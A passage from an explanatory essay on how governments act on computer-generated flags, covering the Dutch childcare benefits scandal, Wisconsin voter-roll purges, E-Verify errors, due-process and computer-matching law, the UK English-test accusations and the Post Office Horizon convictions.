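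Scoring also changes which innocent people are investigated. If a city investigates 1,000 of its 30,000 recipients at random each year, someone has about a 1 in 160 chance of being picked more than once in four years. Ranking recipients by risk score tends to pick the same people again, because many of the features that produce a high score hardly change. A single mother who speaks little Dutch is likely to be near the top again next year unless the city takes into account that it has already cleared her. Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that one woman flagged in Rotterdam, a Moroccan-born mother of two called Imane, had been investigated repeatedly.

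A good model could reduce needless investigations overall while making life worse for a small group. An agency can limit this harm by choosing some cases at random and not reinvestigating people it has recently cleared. It can also make investigations less burdensome, for instance by checking records it already holds before asking for documents or visiting anyone.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

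The most serious harm came from what the Dutch tax authority did to parents after selecting them for investigation. The authority paid an allowance towards the cost of childcare, and parents paid the rest. It used a machine-learned model to choose some of the parents it investigated. The Dutch Data Protection Authority criticised the model for using, among other things, whether someone was a Dutch national. It remains unclear how many investigations began with the model.

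Once under investigation, parents had to prove that they had paid their full share. If they could not, the authority could reclaim the whole allowance. For example, a mother who received €10,000 in a year and had to contribute €2,000 could owe the full €10,000 if she had receipts for only €1,800. The Council of State, the country's highest court for most disputes with the government, accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

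The authority could also label a parent's conduct as intentional or grossly negligent, which made it harder to repay the debt in affordable instalments. A parent who had lost a receipt might therefore face the same demand as a fraudster.

According to the Pulitzer Center article, nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. Some fell into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

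A model that used nationality helped decide who came under suspicion, but it was officials and courts that required people to repay €10,000 over a missing €200. Random selection would have spread the harm more evenly, but any parent with incomplete receipts could still have been ruined. Even if a score only selects cases, it can therefore lead to serious harm when the process that follows is unfair.

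### Compensation so far

By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). The scheme compensates parents for the money wrongly reclaimed, then adds 25% of that amount for material damage and €500 for every half-year the problems lasted. Every recognised parent gets at least €30,000. After six years of trouble, the mother in the example would be due €10,000 for the reclaimed money, €2,500 for material damage and €6,000 for the time. This comes to €18,500, so she would receive the €30,000 minimum instead.

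About 60% of recognised parents received exactly the minimum, and the average payment was about €40,400. By the end of 2025, these payments totalled just over €1.7 billion. The whole recovery operation, which also includes debt relief and support for families, had cost about €6.9 billion by then.

The compensation scheme has made errors in both directions. The government told parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) that an initial quick check had missed 14,805 parents whom a fuller assessment later found to be victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that, according to seven people closely involved in the assessments, the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, which would be almost half of the total. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds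 that the ministry did not expressly dispute this, but said nobody could establish a number without reassessing every file. The government does not plan to ask for the money back.

With a generous minimum, fewer parents had to prove exactly what they had lost. But according to NRC, recognising so many people who were not victims also delayed help for those who were.

Parents who want more than the standard amounts, for example because they lost a home or a business, have to make a separate claim. About 19,000 had done so by March 2026, and the government had settled 3,300 of the claims. One foundation that handles them was completing about 300 a month in September, but it needed to complete at least 675 a month for every eligible parent to receive an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*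 (2026).

Going to court has not reliably made the process faster. By the end of 2025, judges had set the compensation agency 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases, and it had missed 14,083 of them. In December 2026 the Council of State concluded that it could not set a realistic deadline for overdue decisions on actual losses. It will keep giving the agency the standard two weeks, according to the Raad van State's *Geen realistische beslistermijn vast te stellen bij besluiten Dienst Toeslagen* (2026).

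Some of the children are now bringing their own claims. According to the parliamentary question *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent in a judgment published on 25 November 2026. Other families want the authorities to re-examine decisions to take their children into care. The government had promised to review all of those files, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the review would not go ahead for now.

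## Notices, deadlines and what happens to people who do not answer

Dutch parents under investigation could lose their whole childcare allowance over a few missing receipts. Other agencies ask for much less, sometimes only a reply to a postcard, but eligible people still lose out because they don't reply.

In an invented example, an agency flags 1,000 people as ineligible, and 300 of them are in fact eligible. It writes to all 1,000 and removes anyone who does not prove their eligibility within 30 days. Of the 300 eligible people, 120 send good evidence and stay. The agency removes the other 180 because 30 send evidence that is too weak and 150 never reply.

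Suppose a court then gives the agency the burden of persuasion, so that anyone who replies stays unless the agency can show they are ineligible. This lets the 30 people with weak evidence stay. The 150 who never replied still lose their place, because the agency removes them when the deadline passes without weighing any evidence. To protect them, the court would have to change the default outcome for people who do not reply.

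### Two defaults compared

The number of people wrongly harmed, H, is

H = N × W × s

where N is the number of flags, W is, as before, the share of flags that are wrong, and s is the share of wrongly flagged people who do not answer successfully. In the example, H is 1,000 × 30% × 60%, or 180. An agency can reduce N and W by checking its own records before it writes to anyone. It can reduce s with a clearer letter, a longer deadline or a telephone call.

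The agency can also reverse the default and keep everyone on the list unless it can prove they are ineligible. Suppose its investigators prove this for 420 of the 700 ineligible people and wrongly conclude that six eligible people are ineligible. Suppose also that no ineligible person passes as eligible under the original default.

| | Remove unless proved eligible | Keep unless proved ineligible |
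|---|---|---|
| Eligible people removed | 180 | 6 |
| Ineligible people kept | 0 | 280 |
| Total errors | 180 | 286 |

Removing people by default produces fewer errors in total, but every error removes an eligible person. Keeping people by default spares 174 eligible people from removal but leaves 280 more ineligible people on the list. Keeping people is the better default if wrongly removing an eligible person is more than about 1.6 times (280/174) as bad as missing an ineligible one.

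### How sure an agency should be before it acts

The same comparison gives a rule for a single case. Let p be the probability that a flagged person is ineligible, C the cost of acting wrongly against an eligible person, and M the cost of missing an ineligible one. If the agency acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × M. It should act only if doing nothing would cost more, which means

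p > C / (C + M)

If a wrongful removal and a missed case are equally bad, the agency should act when p exceeds 50%. If a wrongful removal is four times as bad, p has to exceed 80%, and if it is nine times as bad, 90%.

People will disagree about C and M, and both depend on the action. A letter takes some of an eligible person's time and causes some worry, so an agency can justify sending one on fairly weak evidence. Stopping the rent money of a family with no savings does far more harm. An agency that suspends payment on the day it sends the letter is using the same threshold for both steps, despite that difference in harm.

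### What silence adds

An agency might reasonably say that it acts on more than the flag, because the person also failed to reply. How much this adds depends on how often eligible people fail to reply too. In terms of odds,

odds after silence = odds before × (share of ineligible people who stay silent / share of eligible people who stay silent)

Before the agency in the example sends its letters, a flagged person has a 70% chance of being ineligible (odds of 700 to 300). If none of the ineligible people reply and only half of the eligible people do, a failure to reply doubles those odds and raises the chance to 82%. That would justify removal if a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed case, but not if it is nine times as bad. If the letter worked well enough that only 5% of eligible people failed to reply, the chance would rise to 98%.

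When letters get lost in the post, a failure to reply is weaker evidence that someone is ineligible. If 40% of letters to eligible people go astray, at least 40% of those people will not reply, so silence can multiply the odds of ineligibility by no more than 2.5, however clear the letter is. The evidence is weaker still if other eligible people take the letter for a scam or cannot read it.

### Wisconsin's postcards

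In October 2017, Wisconsin received a list of 341,855 registered voters who might have moved. It came from the Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC), a non-profit that compares member states' voter rolls with driver's licence, postal and other records. Some people were on the list because they had registered a car at a business address, a holiday home or their child's college.

The state sent each of them a postcard, and 6,153 people replied that they still lived at the address. It removed the other 335,702 from the roll. When some of them turned up to vote in a primary the following February, the state restored 12,133 registrations because of doubts about the data. It listed most of the remaining suspected movers in separate poll books for that year's later elections. Anyone in those books who still lived at the old address could sign and vote.

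ERIC's rules stop states from giving its lists to researchers, but Wisconsin's poll books are public. Huber, Meredith and colleagues (2021), in *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors*, collected these books from a random sample of precincts and compared them with the state's voter files. They estimated that at least 4% of the people in the books voted in 2018 at the address that ERIC had flagged as out of date.

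The true share of people who had not moved was higher, because this method cannot detect those who stayed and did not vote. About 9% of suspected movers who voted in Wisconsin that year voted at the flagged address. The researchers think this figure is probably too high, since a vote at an old address is easier to trace than one at a new address.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of s. If the 12,133 restored voters had not moved, Wisconsin wrongly flagged at least 28,000 people, counting those who returned the card and those who voted at the old address. Only 22% of these people had returned the card, so s was at least 78%.

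Failing to answer the state's postcard added almost no evidence that a person had moved. Most people on the list had moved, but fewer than 2% of the list wrote back to say that they had not. Excluding those people could raise the share of genuine movers among the rest by less than two percentage points.

Huber and colleagues suggest treating an undeliverable card differently from an unanswered one. The post office returned 83,743 of Wisconsin's cards, which is some evidence that those voters had moved. The other 251,959 received no reply.

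The errors also affected minority voters more often than white voters. The researchers estimated each voter's race as a probability and found that about 6.5% of minority voters in the books voted at the flagged address, compared with 2.7% of white voters. Differences in turnout do not explain the gap, because among those who voted, the figures were about 21% for Black voters and 10% for white voters. Living in a block of flats or a large household, which the researchers had expected to confuse the matching, did not explain it either. They suspect that minority voters move more often, which makes it harder to tell which of several addresses is the latest. The gap shrank by about a third when they compared voters within the same municipality.

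Most of the people ERIC flagged had moved, so Huber and colleagues do not think states should stop using it. Wisconsin's separate poll books were a cheap way to limit the harm, since a wrongly flagged voter could correct the mistake by signing at the polling place. It would have been better to have them ready for the February primary.

Ohio gives voters longer to respond. If someone does not vote for two years, the state sends a prepaid card asking whether they still live at the same address. It removes from the rolls anyone who neither returns the card nor votes during the next four years. In 2012 Ohio sent 1.5 million cards and got back about 60,000, or 4%, according to the blog State of Elections (2019). Unless nearly all the recipients had moved, most of those who should have returned a card did not.

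The Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the process in *Husted v. A. Philip Randolph Institute* (2018). According to Justia's summary, the majority rejected the argument that an unreturned card is worthless as evidence, calling it a "dubious empirical conclusion" that conflicted with Congress's judgment. Wisconsin's experience suggests that the argument was close to right about the card. Ohio's four-year wait is a better safeguard because a voter can cancel the process just by voting, but it does little for someone who stays at the same address and skips two presidential elections.

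### E-Verify and the right to keep working

E-Verify is the federal system that US employers use to check whether a new worker may legally work. Nearly 1.4 million employers used it in mid-2025, most of them voluntarily, according to Migration Information Source. It relies on some of the same Social Security and immigration records as SAVE and also flags citizens whose records are out of date.

The employer enters the worker's details into E-Verify, which compares them with government records. If neither the computer nor a manual review can confirm that the person may work, E-Verify issues a "tentative nonconfirmation". According to E-Verify's *Tentative Nonconfirmations (Mismatches)*, the employer must then tell the worker privately and hand over a notice. The worker has ten working days from the flag to say whether they will contest it. Those who contest it then have eight working days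 to contact the right agency.

Until the result becomes final, the employer may not dismiss the worker, delay their training or cut their pay. This is much better than the first round of the UK's child benefit checks, which stopped every family's payments before asking questions. But the flag still stands if the worker says nothing for ten working days, and the employer then closes the case and may dismiss them.

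The most recent independent evaluation of the system's accuracy is from 2012, when the research firm Westat examined 8.2 million cases from the 2009 financial year. USCIS's *Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings* reports that 0.3% of the workers E-Verify eventually cleared had first received a tentative nonconfirmation. The rate varied widely by status:

| Authorised workers | Share flagged before being cleared |
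|---|---|
| US citizens | 0.2% |
| Permanent residents | 0.7% |
| Other noncitizens with permission to work | 4.2% |

The rate also differed among citizens. In the spring of 2008, it was 3.2% for naturalised citizens and 0.1% for those born in the country, according to *E-Verify*, testimony to Congress by Jessie Hahn (2025), a lawyer at the National Immigration Law Center.

These rates leave out authorised workers who never got the flag corrected. Westat estimated that 11,948 of them received a final nonconfirmation in 2009, about 6% of all who received one. Many had probably never heard about the flag, because workers could then learn of one only through their employer's notice (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2019). Some employers gave no notice because they did not understand the rules, and others because they could not find a worker they had checked before the job began.

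Westat could not count the wrongly flagged workers whose employers never told them about the flag. It assumed that employers properly informed 70% of wrongly flagged workers and that 92% of those informed successfully contested the flag. On these assumptions, about 36% of wrongly flagged workers received a wrongful final result, and E-Verify must have wrongly flagged about 33,700 workers to produce 11,948 such results. If employers had informed everyone, the share would have fallen to 8% and the number of wrongful final results to about 2,700, without any improvement in the data.

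The total depends heavily on the 70%. If employers had informed only half of the wrongly flagged workers, the same number of successful challenges would imply about 25,000 wrongful final results, more than twice Westat's estimate.

Workers who responded to a flag could still fail the check. Workers cleared about 7,700 flags with the Social Security Administration, but its staff had entered only 40% of them in the tracking system. An automatic recheck cleared the others just before their results became final, but it covered only cases that the employer had marked as referred. In the spring of 2025, a technical fault may have led E-Verify to issue final nonconfirmations to people who had already gone to a Social Security office, according to E-Verify's *Alert* (2025). E-Verify told employers to run the checks again and not to dismiss anyone in the meantime.

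US Citizenship and Immigration Services has since added a way to email workers directly, although workers do not have to give an address, according to USCIS's *Summary of the Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings*. Employers had little reason to fear punishment for failing to pass on a notice. By February 2011, the agency's compliance staff had not expelled any employer from the system. More recent enforcement has focused on whether companies run the checks. In November 2026 the government flagged 1,579 federal contractors over possible compliance gaps and gave them until 16 December, according to *Trump admin targets federal contractors with $53B in E-Verify crackdown* (Betz and Mizell, 2026).

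### What an uncontested job flag means

Employers ran more than 43 million E-Verify checks in the 2024 financial year, and about 729,000 produced a mismatch. Workers cleared 72,121 of these mismatches and contested another 7,323 without success. They did not contest 234,660, and the remaining 414,966 were unresolved or still in process. Rosemary Jenks (2025) gave these figures in *E-Verify*, her congressional testimony in favour of the system, and told the committee that an uncontested flag "generally means they were unauthorized aliens".

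Workers usually know whether they may legally work, and someone about to lose a job has a much better reason to respond than someone who gets a postcard about their address. But nobody has checked a random sample of the workers who didn't contest a flag, and 91% of those who contested one and got a result were authorised. Forum Together's *Error Rates in E-Verify* treats the status of workers who didn't contest as unknown.

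If Westat's 2009 assumptions still held, about 40,000 authorised workers would be among the 657,000 who were not cleared in 2024. Jenks's claim would then be correct for 94% of them. The number of authorised workers could be lower now that some workers receive emails, or higher if employers are worse at passing on notices than Westat assumed.

An earlier Westat evaluation estimated that E-Verify cleared about half of the unauthorised workers whose details employers submitted, mainly because they used someone else's identity. These workers may therefore face no questions, while a naturalised citizen using her own name has to visit a government office.

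### The work of answering

*Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) divides the burdens of dealing with the state into three kinds. Learning costs are the effort of finding out what a programme requires. Compliance costs are the time and expense of meeting its demands, such as filling in forms and finding documents. Psychological costs include stress and stigma.

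If E-Verify flags a naturalised citizen with a new warehouse job, she has to work out what "tentative nonconfirmation" means and which agency to contact. She may need to find her naturalisation certificate and lose a morning's wages visiting an office. The flag also gives her new employer a reason to wonder whether she is in the country legally. The rules forbid the employer to punish her for the flag, but they can't remove that suspicion.

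The evidence is mixed at best for some economists' argument that such hurdles can be useful because people who really need a benefit will take more trouble to get it. Moynihan's *Is economics changing its mind about administrative burdens?* quotes a study which found that closing field offices made disability programmes worse at reaching the people who qualified. It also describes research by Moynihan and colleagues that linked poor physical and mental health to greater difficulty in overcoming administrative burdens.

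If severe illness makes people both more likely to qualify for disability benefits and less likely to open their post, a missing reply may be evidence that the person is eligible. An agency that removes people who do not answer would then remove some of those with the strongest claims.

### Why make the flagged person prove it?

Flagged people often hold the best evidence, so it makes sense to ask them for facts only they can supply. But that does not justify asking them for documents the government already has, as Texas did before checking its licence files.

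Replying also takes little effort for most people. NumbersUSA (2023), which campaigns for lower immigration, argues that E-Verify gives workers time and instructions to correct a mismatch and that most can do so by phone. That is a fair description of a simple case, but Hahn counters that more than a third of contested cases in 2012 took longer than eight business days to resolve. The option to phone also doesn't help workers whose employers never told them about the flag.

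Whether it saves time overall for the agency to check its files before asking the person depends on what share of the flagged people are eligible. Suppose a clerk needs 20 minutes to look through the files for each flag, while an eligible person needs three hours to respond. For 1,000 flags, the clerk's work takes 333 hours. If 300 of the people are eligible, their replies take 900 hours, so it saves time for the clerk to check first, provided that the files usually settle the question. If only 50 are eligible, their replies take 150 hours, and asking them is faster. An agency that counts only its own staff time will ask the person in both cases.

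Asking a flagged person to prove eligibility again can be unfair, even though every applicant has to prove it once. An applicant expects questions and chooses when to apply, while a flagged person may have shown the right document ten years ago, had the claim accepted and thrown the papers away. Asking again is easier to justify when circumstances change often. Someone who receives an income-tested benefit can reasonably expect to report this month's wages, though not to explain a payslip from five years ago.

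### Why make the agency prove it?

The agency decides what to infer from the data and can set how weak a match will trigger a flag. If other people bear the consequences of its mistakes, it has little reason to be careful. Robodebt and MiDAS both raised debts against people who had not answered, so the agencies could act on poor inferences with little effort. Agencies do not cause every error, however. An employer may mistype a name, or a worker may forget to report a name change.

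The agency also has data and trained staff. In E-Verify cases that reached immigration staff, Westat estimated that 42% of final nonconfirmations would have gone to authorised workers if nobody had reviewed the records before the worker received the first flag. With that review, which served as independent verification, the figure was 10%.

If the agency must prove everything, an ineligible person can stay on the list by ignoring its letters. In the earlier example, 280 people did. Agencies can reduce that number by asking employers, banks or other departments for evidence, but sometimes only the person has it.

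Contacting people several times, by different means, would make silence stronger evidence that a person is ineligible. Suppose each attempt gets a reply from 60% of the eligible people who have not yet answered. After a letter, a text message and a phone call, only about 6% of eligible people would still be silent. In the example, that is 19 of the 300 eligible people, and a silent person would have a 97% chance of being ineligible. The agency could then remove most of the 700 ineligible people with far fewer mistakes. Real attempts would do somewhat worse, since someone in hospital may miss all three and an old file may have the wrong phone number as well as the wrong address.

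An agency can correct an error once for thousands of people, which no individual worker can do. Jenks's testimony cites a USCIS estimate that E-Verify's citizenship mismatches fell by about 39% after it began checking naturalisation records automatically. When Westat evaluated the system, a worker who won her case might not even have got her own record fixed, because the staff who cleared her had no authority to change the databases. They could leave a note about the error, but her next employer might get the same flag.

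Automatic checks of this kind cannot find every record because, as with SAVE, the number needed for the search may be missing. Westat recommended letting workers who said they were citizens supply a passport or their old immigration number before E-Verify issued a flag. The worker would still have to provide the missing information, but she would do it while filling in the hiring form, before she was under suspicion or facing a deadline.

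## What courts and statutes require an agency to prove

E-Verify's rules protect a worker's job while she contests a flag, but no general law gives the same protection to everyone flagged by a computer. What an agency must show, and whether it must do so before acting, depends on the country, what the person could lose and sometimes which databases the agency compared.

### Hearings before benefits stop

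The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court treated welfare payments as property for people who qualify for them, and held that a city must offer a hearing before stopping the payments. New York City had been giving recipients seven days' notice and a chance to object in writing, but they could get a full hearing only after the payments had stopped.

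The Court reasoned that an eligible family might have nothing to live on while it waited, and that many recipients could not argue their case well in writing. It required the city to give its reasons, let recipients speak and question the witnesses against them, and leave the decision to someone who had not made the original one. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, predicted that governments would respond by investigating applicants exhaustively before paying them anything, so needy people would instead wait for their aid to begin.

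Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to extend this right to disability benefits. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's payments after reading his answers to a questionnaire and reports from his doctors. To decide whether he should have had a hearing first, the Court weighed three factors, which American courts still use:

- the private interest that the government's action affects;
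- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong result, and how far another safeguard would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra safeguard.

The Court thought that disability benefits mattered less to survival than welfare, because people could receive them regardless of their other income. It considered doctors' written reports a fairly reliable basis for a decision. Eldridge could also recover the missed payments if he won later. In dissent, Justice William Brennan pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture after the benefits stopped.

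The two sides also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. The reversal rate was 58.6% among people who appealed as far as a hearing, and 3.3% overall. The Court said a fair assessment had to consider the overall rate, but using that rate in effect treats every decision that nobody appealed as correct. Errors in a voter check similarly go uncounted when people don't answer the letters they are sent.

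### Applying the three factors to a mass match

Suppose a state compares benefit claims with employers' wage reports and flags 10,000 people. Of these, 3,000 are eligible, and for 2,700 of the 3,000 the software has assigned wages to the wrong weeks. The state suspends benefits for all 10,000 and offers a hearing afterwards.

One of the 2,700 eligible people who lost their payments sues, asking for a hearing before suspension. She might well win if she has no savings, because her interest is then strong and the risk of error is 30%. But if only one eligible person in ten asks for a hearing, and all of them succeed, the new right protects 300 people and leaves 2,700 without their money.

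Repairing the software would correct many more errors than holding hearings. If 500 people, some of them ineligible, ask for hearings at $300 each, the hearings cost $150,000 and correct 300 errors, or $500 per error. If the repair cost $200,000, that would be far too much to spend on one claimant's case, but it comes to about $74 for each of the 2,700 errors. A judge who compares the claimant's loss with the cost of her hearing does not have to calculate the cost per error of either remedy.

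The *Mathews* test allows a court to consider how often a matching rule errs across all cases and to count a better rule as a substitute safeguard. The Court said that procedural rules depend on the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". But it is difficult to get evidence of those errors, and a request for a better rule, in front of a judge. Someone contesting her own suspension has little reason to investigate other people's, and the agency can end her case by paying her, as Australia's government tried to do with one of the Robodebt challenges.

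A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected, makes a shared error easier to see. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge found that Idaho's formula for setting the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities was so unreliable that using it violated due process. The claimants did not each have to show how the formula had miscalculated their own budget.

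### What the Computer Matching Act adds

Congress did not leave all of this to judges. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, now part of section 552a of the U.S. Code, applies when a match might cost someone a federal benefit. Before an agency stops, reduces or finally refuses the payments because of the match, or takes other adverse action against the person, it has to do the following:

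1. Independently verify the information that the match produced.
2. Send the person a notice that states its findings and explains that they can contest them.
3. Wait for the person's time to respond to run out. If no other law sets a period for the programme, the person has 30 days from the date the agency sends the notice.

Verification means investigating and confirming the specific facts behind the action. Suppose a match finds a bank account with $9,000 in a claimant's name, when the limit for her benefit is $2,000. The agency has to confirm how much money there was, whether she could use it herself, and when she had it. If the account belongs to her mother and the claimant is on it only to pay her mother's bills, checking whether she could use the money should clear her. Checking the timing would have exposed the error in Robodebt.

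The Act does not say whom the agency must ask. Another part of the same section requires agencies to collect information directly from the person, as far as practicable, when that information could count against them. An agency could therefore begin verification by writing to the claimant. But if she doesn't answer, the agency has confirmed nothing about the account, and on a natural reading of the Act it would have to ask the bank. Once it has verified the facts and sent her its findings, it may act if she does not respond.

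Congress loosened the verification rule in 1990. An agency's Data Integrity Board, a panel of its senior officials, can now waive verification if the information consists only of a person's identity and the benefits another agency pays them, and if the board is highly confident that the information is accurate. This exception is sensible because an agency ought to know what it pays. Ortiz quotes the House committee that handled the amendment as still insisting that there was "no general presumption that information obtained from a computer is necessarily correct". Agencies may also act early if waiting would threaten public health or safety.

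The Act has one sanction that does not depend on a complaint. An agency must stop supplying records for a match if it has reason to believe that the recipient is not verifying the results or giving people notice. But the supplying agency must first learn of the failure, and it may have no contact with the people whose payments stop.

### Matches outside the Act

The Act covers only computerised comparisons that check eligibility for federal benefits, recover money paid under them, or use federal personnel and payroll records. It does not cover a search for noncitizens on a voter roll. It also protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it would not have helped foreign students whose names ICE ran through a crime database, even if that search had concerned benefits.

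Congress has specifically exempted other matches. The exemptions cover research that cannot affect decisions about individuals, many uses of tax data, background checks for security clearances, and evidence-gathering by criminal law enforcement agencies that are already investigating a named person. Since 2010 they have also covered searches by the Department of Health and Human Services for potential fraud, waste and abuse. This could affect many people, because the department oversees Medicare and Medicaid.

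In the litigation over SAVE, the Department of Homeland Security argued for a further exception that is not on the list, claiming that the Act does not cover checks of one record at a time. The League of Women Voters' *Plaintiffs’ Combined Reply in Support of Their Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) answers that nothing in the definition supports this distinction, and that Congress would not have needed to exempt some checks on named individuals if the Act never covered such checks. The brief acknowledges that three of the seven agencies in a 2014 GAO review shared the department's reading.

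The plaintiffs seem to have the better argument. Software normally processes a list one name at a time, so if every name in a bulk upload counted as a separate check, an agency could escape the Act just by processing the list in the usual way. Sooknanan ruled against the government on other grounds and left the question open.

### Waivers and changes since 2025

The Act normally requires agencies to sign a detailed public agreement before they begin a match. The Treasury has waived this requirement for many checks that use Do Not Pay, its central system for screening people and companies before the government pays them. The waiver runs from 10 September 2025 to 10 September 2029, according to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Waiver of Computer Matching Agreements for Do Not Pay* (2025).

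The Office of Management and Budget's *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay* (2025) requires agencies to confirm a match independently, notify the person and let them contest the findings. Agencies must also sign a simplified data-sharing agreement that sets out how they will verify results, and publish a notice of the match for public comment.

The waiver removes some of the paperwork that could reveal a bad match before it starts. A full agreement, which lasts at most 18 months before it needs renewing, must include an estimate of the savings and any assessments of how accurate the records are. The simpler agreement doesn't have to include the estimate or the assessments. An agency that knows its data are poor may therefore have one less occasion to write that down, although it must still check each result.

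The number of affected programmes is growing. *Treasury publishes new Do Not Pay matching program notice*, from the National Association of Counties (NACo), reports that in May 2026 the Treasury announced it would compare the records of about 40 of its own programmes with Do Not Pay. Do Not Pay does not automatically stop a payment when it finds a match, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Centralizing Access to Data to Prevent Improper Payments*.

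The *Pre-Payment Fraud Prevention and Treasury Data Access Act*, a bill that has passed the U.S. House of Representatives, would go further. It would stop treating a Do Not Pay check as a matching programme if the check met several conditions. The system would have to return only a yes-or-no answer, and the agency could keep the data for no more than 30 days and submit no more than 20 records at a time for a programme.

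The bill forbids adverse action based solely on information from Do Not Pay. But it requires further independent checks only "when necessary or appropriate" or when another law requires them. Its rule on adverse action does not mention notice or time to reply. Someone whose record went through in a batch of 20 could have weaker protection than someone in a batch of 21. The Senate received the bill on 9 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *Comments*.

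### The English-test cases

In Britain, no statute of this kind governed one of the largest mass accusations of cheating in the country's immigration system. It began in February 2014, when the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast secret footage of stand-ins taking TOEIC, a spoken English test, in place of visa applicants. The Home Office asked the American organisation that ran the test, Educational Testing Service (ETS), to find out who else had cheated.

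ETS used voice-recognition software to look for the same voice in recordings that belonged to different candidates. If the software found a match, two trained listeners compared the recordings. If both heard the same voice, ETS classed the tests as invalid. It classed others as "questionable", mainly because it had found a lot of cheating at the candidate's test centre.

The National Audit Office's 2019 investigation gave the results for the 58,459 tests taken in the UK between 2011 and 2014:

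| ETS's classification | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 33,663 | 58% |
| Questionable | 22,476 | 38% |
| No evidence of cheating | 2,320 | 4% |

The Home Office refused or cancelled the visas of thousands of people with invalid results. People with questionable results could often take another test or attend an interview. Many of the accused could appeal only after leaving the country, until the Court of Appeal held in *Ahsan* (2017) that this was not an adequate remedy for people who needed to give oral evidence and could not do so from abroad.

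At an appeal, the Home Office relied mostly on general statements about how ETS had worked and a spreadsheet entry showing that the person's test was invalid. In *SM and Qadir* (2016), the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals on points of law, considered how far this evidence went. English lawyers speak of an "evidential burden", which is close to the burden of production, and a "legal burden", the burden of persuasion. The tribunal applied them in stages:

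1. The Home Office had to produce enough evidence of cheating to call for an answer.
2. The applicant then had to offer an innocent explanation that was at least plausible.
3. If the applicant did so, the Home Office had to prove that cheating was nevertheless more likely than not.

The Home Office passed the first stage only narrowly. Its witnesses were civil servants with no expertise in voice recognition. Dr Philip Harrison, a forensic speech expert who gave evidence for the applicants, criticised the lack of information about the software's error rate and the listeners' training. The two applicants described taking their tests and answered questions before the tribunal, and the Home Office failed to prove that they had been dishonest.

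The Home Office then obtained better evidence from Professor Peter French, another speech expert, who estimated that the false positive rate was well under 1% after both listeners had checked a match. Even if all 58,459 tests had been honest, a 1% rate would have produced about 585 invalid results, so fewer than 2% of the 33,663 accusations would have been wrong. A low false positive rate is much more reassuring in this case than in a search for noncitizens on a voter roll, because the system flagged more than half of the tests it checked.

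But the estimate covers only one kind of error. It omits cases where the listeners correctly recognised a professional stand-in's voice, but ETS or a corrupt test centre had attached the recording to the wrong candidate. If that happened to one invalid recording in 50, it would add about 670 false accusations. Some people obtained their recordings and found that the voice was not theirs. This proved little, because both a cheat and an honest candidate with the wrong file would hear someone else's voice.

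In *DK and RK* (2022), the Upper Tribunal rejected these objections and dismissed both appeals. It described the Home Office's evidence as "amply sufficient" to require an answer, and was not persuaded that mix-ups in the recordings were more than a theoretical possibility.

The Home Office had the burden of persuasion in both *SM and Qadir* and *DK and RK*, but the department's standard evidence carried more weight in the second decision, so applicants had to produce more in response. A believable account of the test day could be enough after *SM and Qadir*, but after *DK and RK* someone who could only deny cheating was likely to lose. Speaking good English at the hearing did not disprove cheating, because the tribunal had accepted in an earlier case that fluent people might have reasons to cheat.

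An honest candidate would have had trouble finding better evidence. By 2022 the tests were at least eight years old, and ETS and the test centres had held any useful records of who sat where. The tribunal may well have been right that most of the accused had cheated, but it is harder to see how those who had not could have proved it.

By the time of the National Audit Office's report, tribunals had heard about 12,500 appeals from people affected, and about 3,600 (29%) had succeeded. The success rate does not measure how many accusations were false, because some people won on other grounds, such as their family life in Britain, and many of the accused had left without a hearing.

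### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly when it produced a record, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The House committee rejected this presumption.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 previously required prosecutors to show that a computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. It argued that most computer errors were obvious or came from data-entry mistakes, and that nobody could realistically certify every part of a complex system. Parliament abolished the requirement in 1999, which left the older common-law presumption in place.

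Formally, a defendant only has to point to some evidence that the computer may have been faulty to displace the presumption that it was working properly. The prosecution must then prove that the computer was reliable. But evidence of a fault is usually in error logs and engineers' reports that belong to the other side.

Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, built by Fujitsu, sometimes reported shortfalls in branches where no money was missing. More than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices were convicted of theft, false accounting or similar offences in cases that used its data. The Post Office itself brought most of these prosecutions. Before her 2010 trial over a shortfall of about £74,000, Seema Misra repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's records. The trial went ahead without them, and the jury found her guilty.

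The High Court found in 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause such shortfalls. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It held that the Post Office had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof" by treating a shortfall shown in Horizon as a real loss and expecting the accused to explain it.

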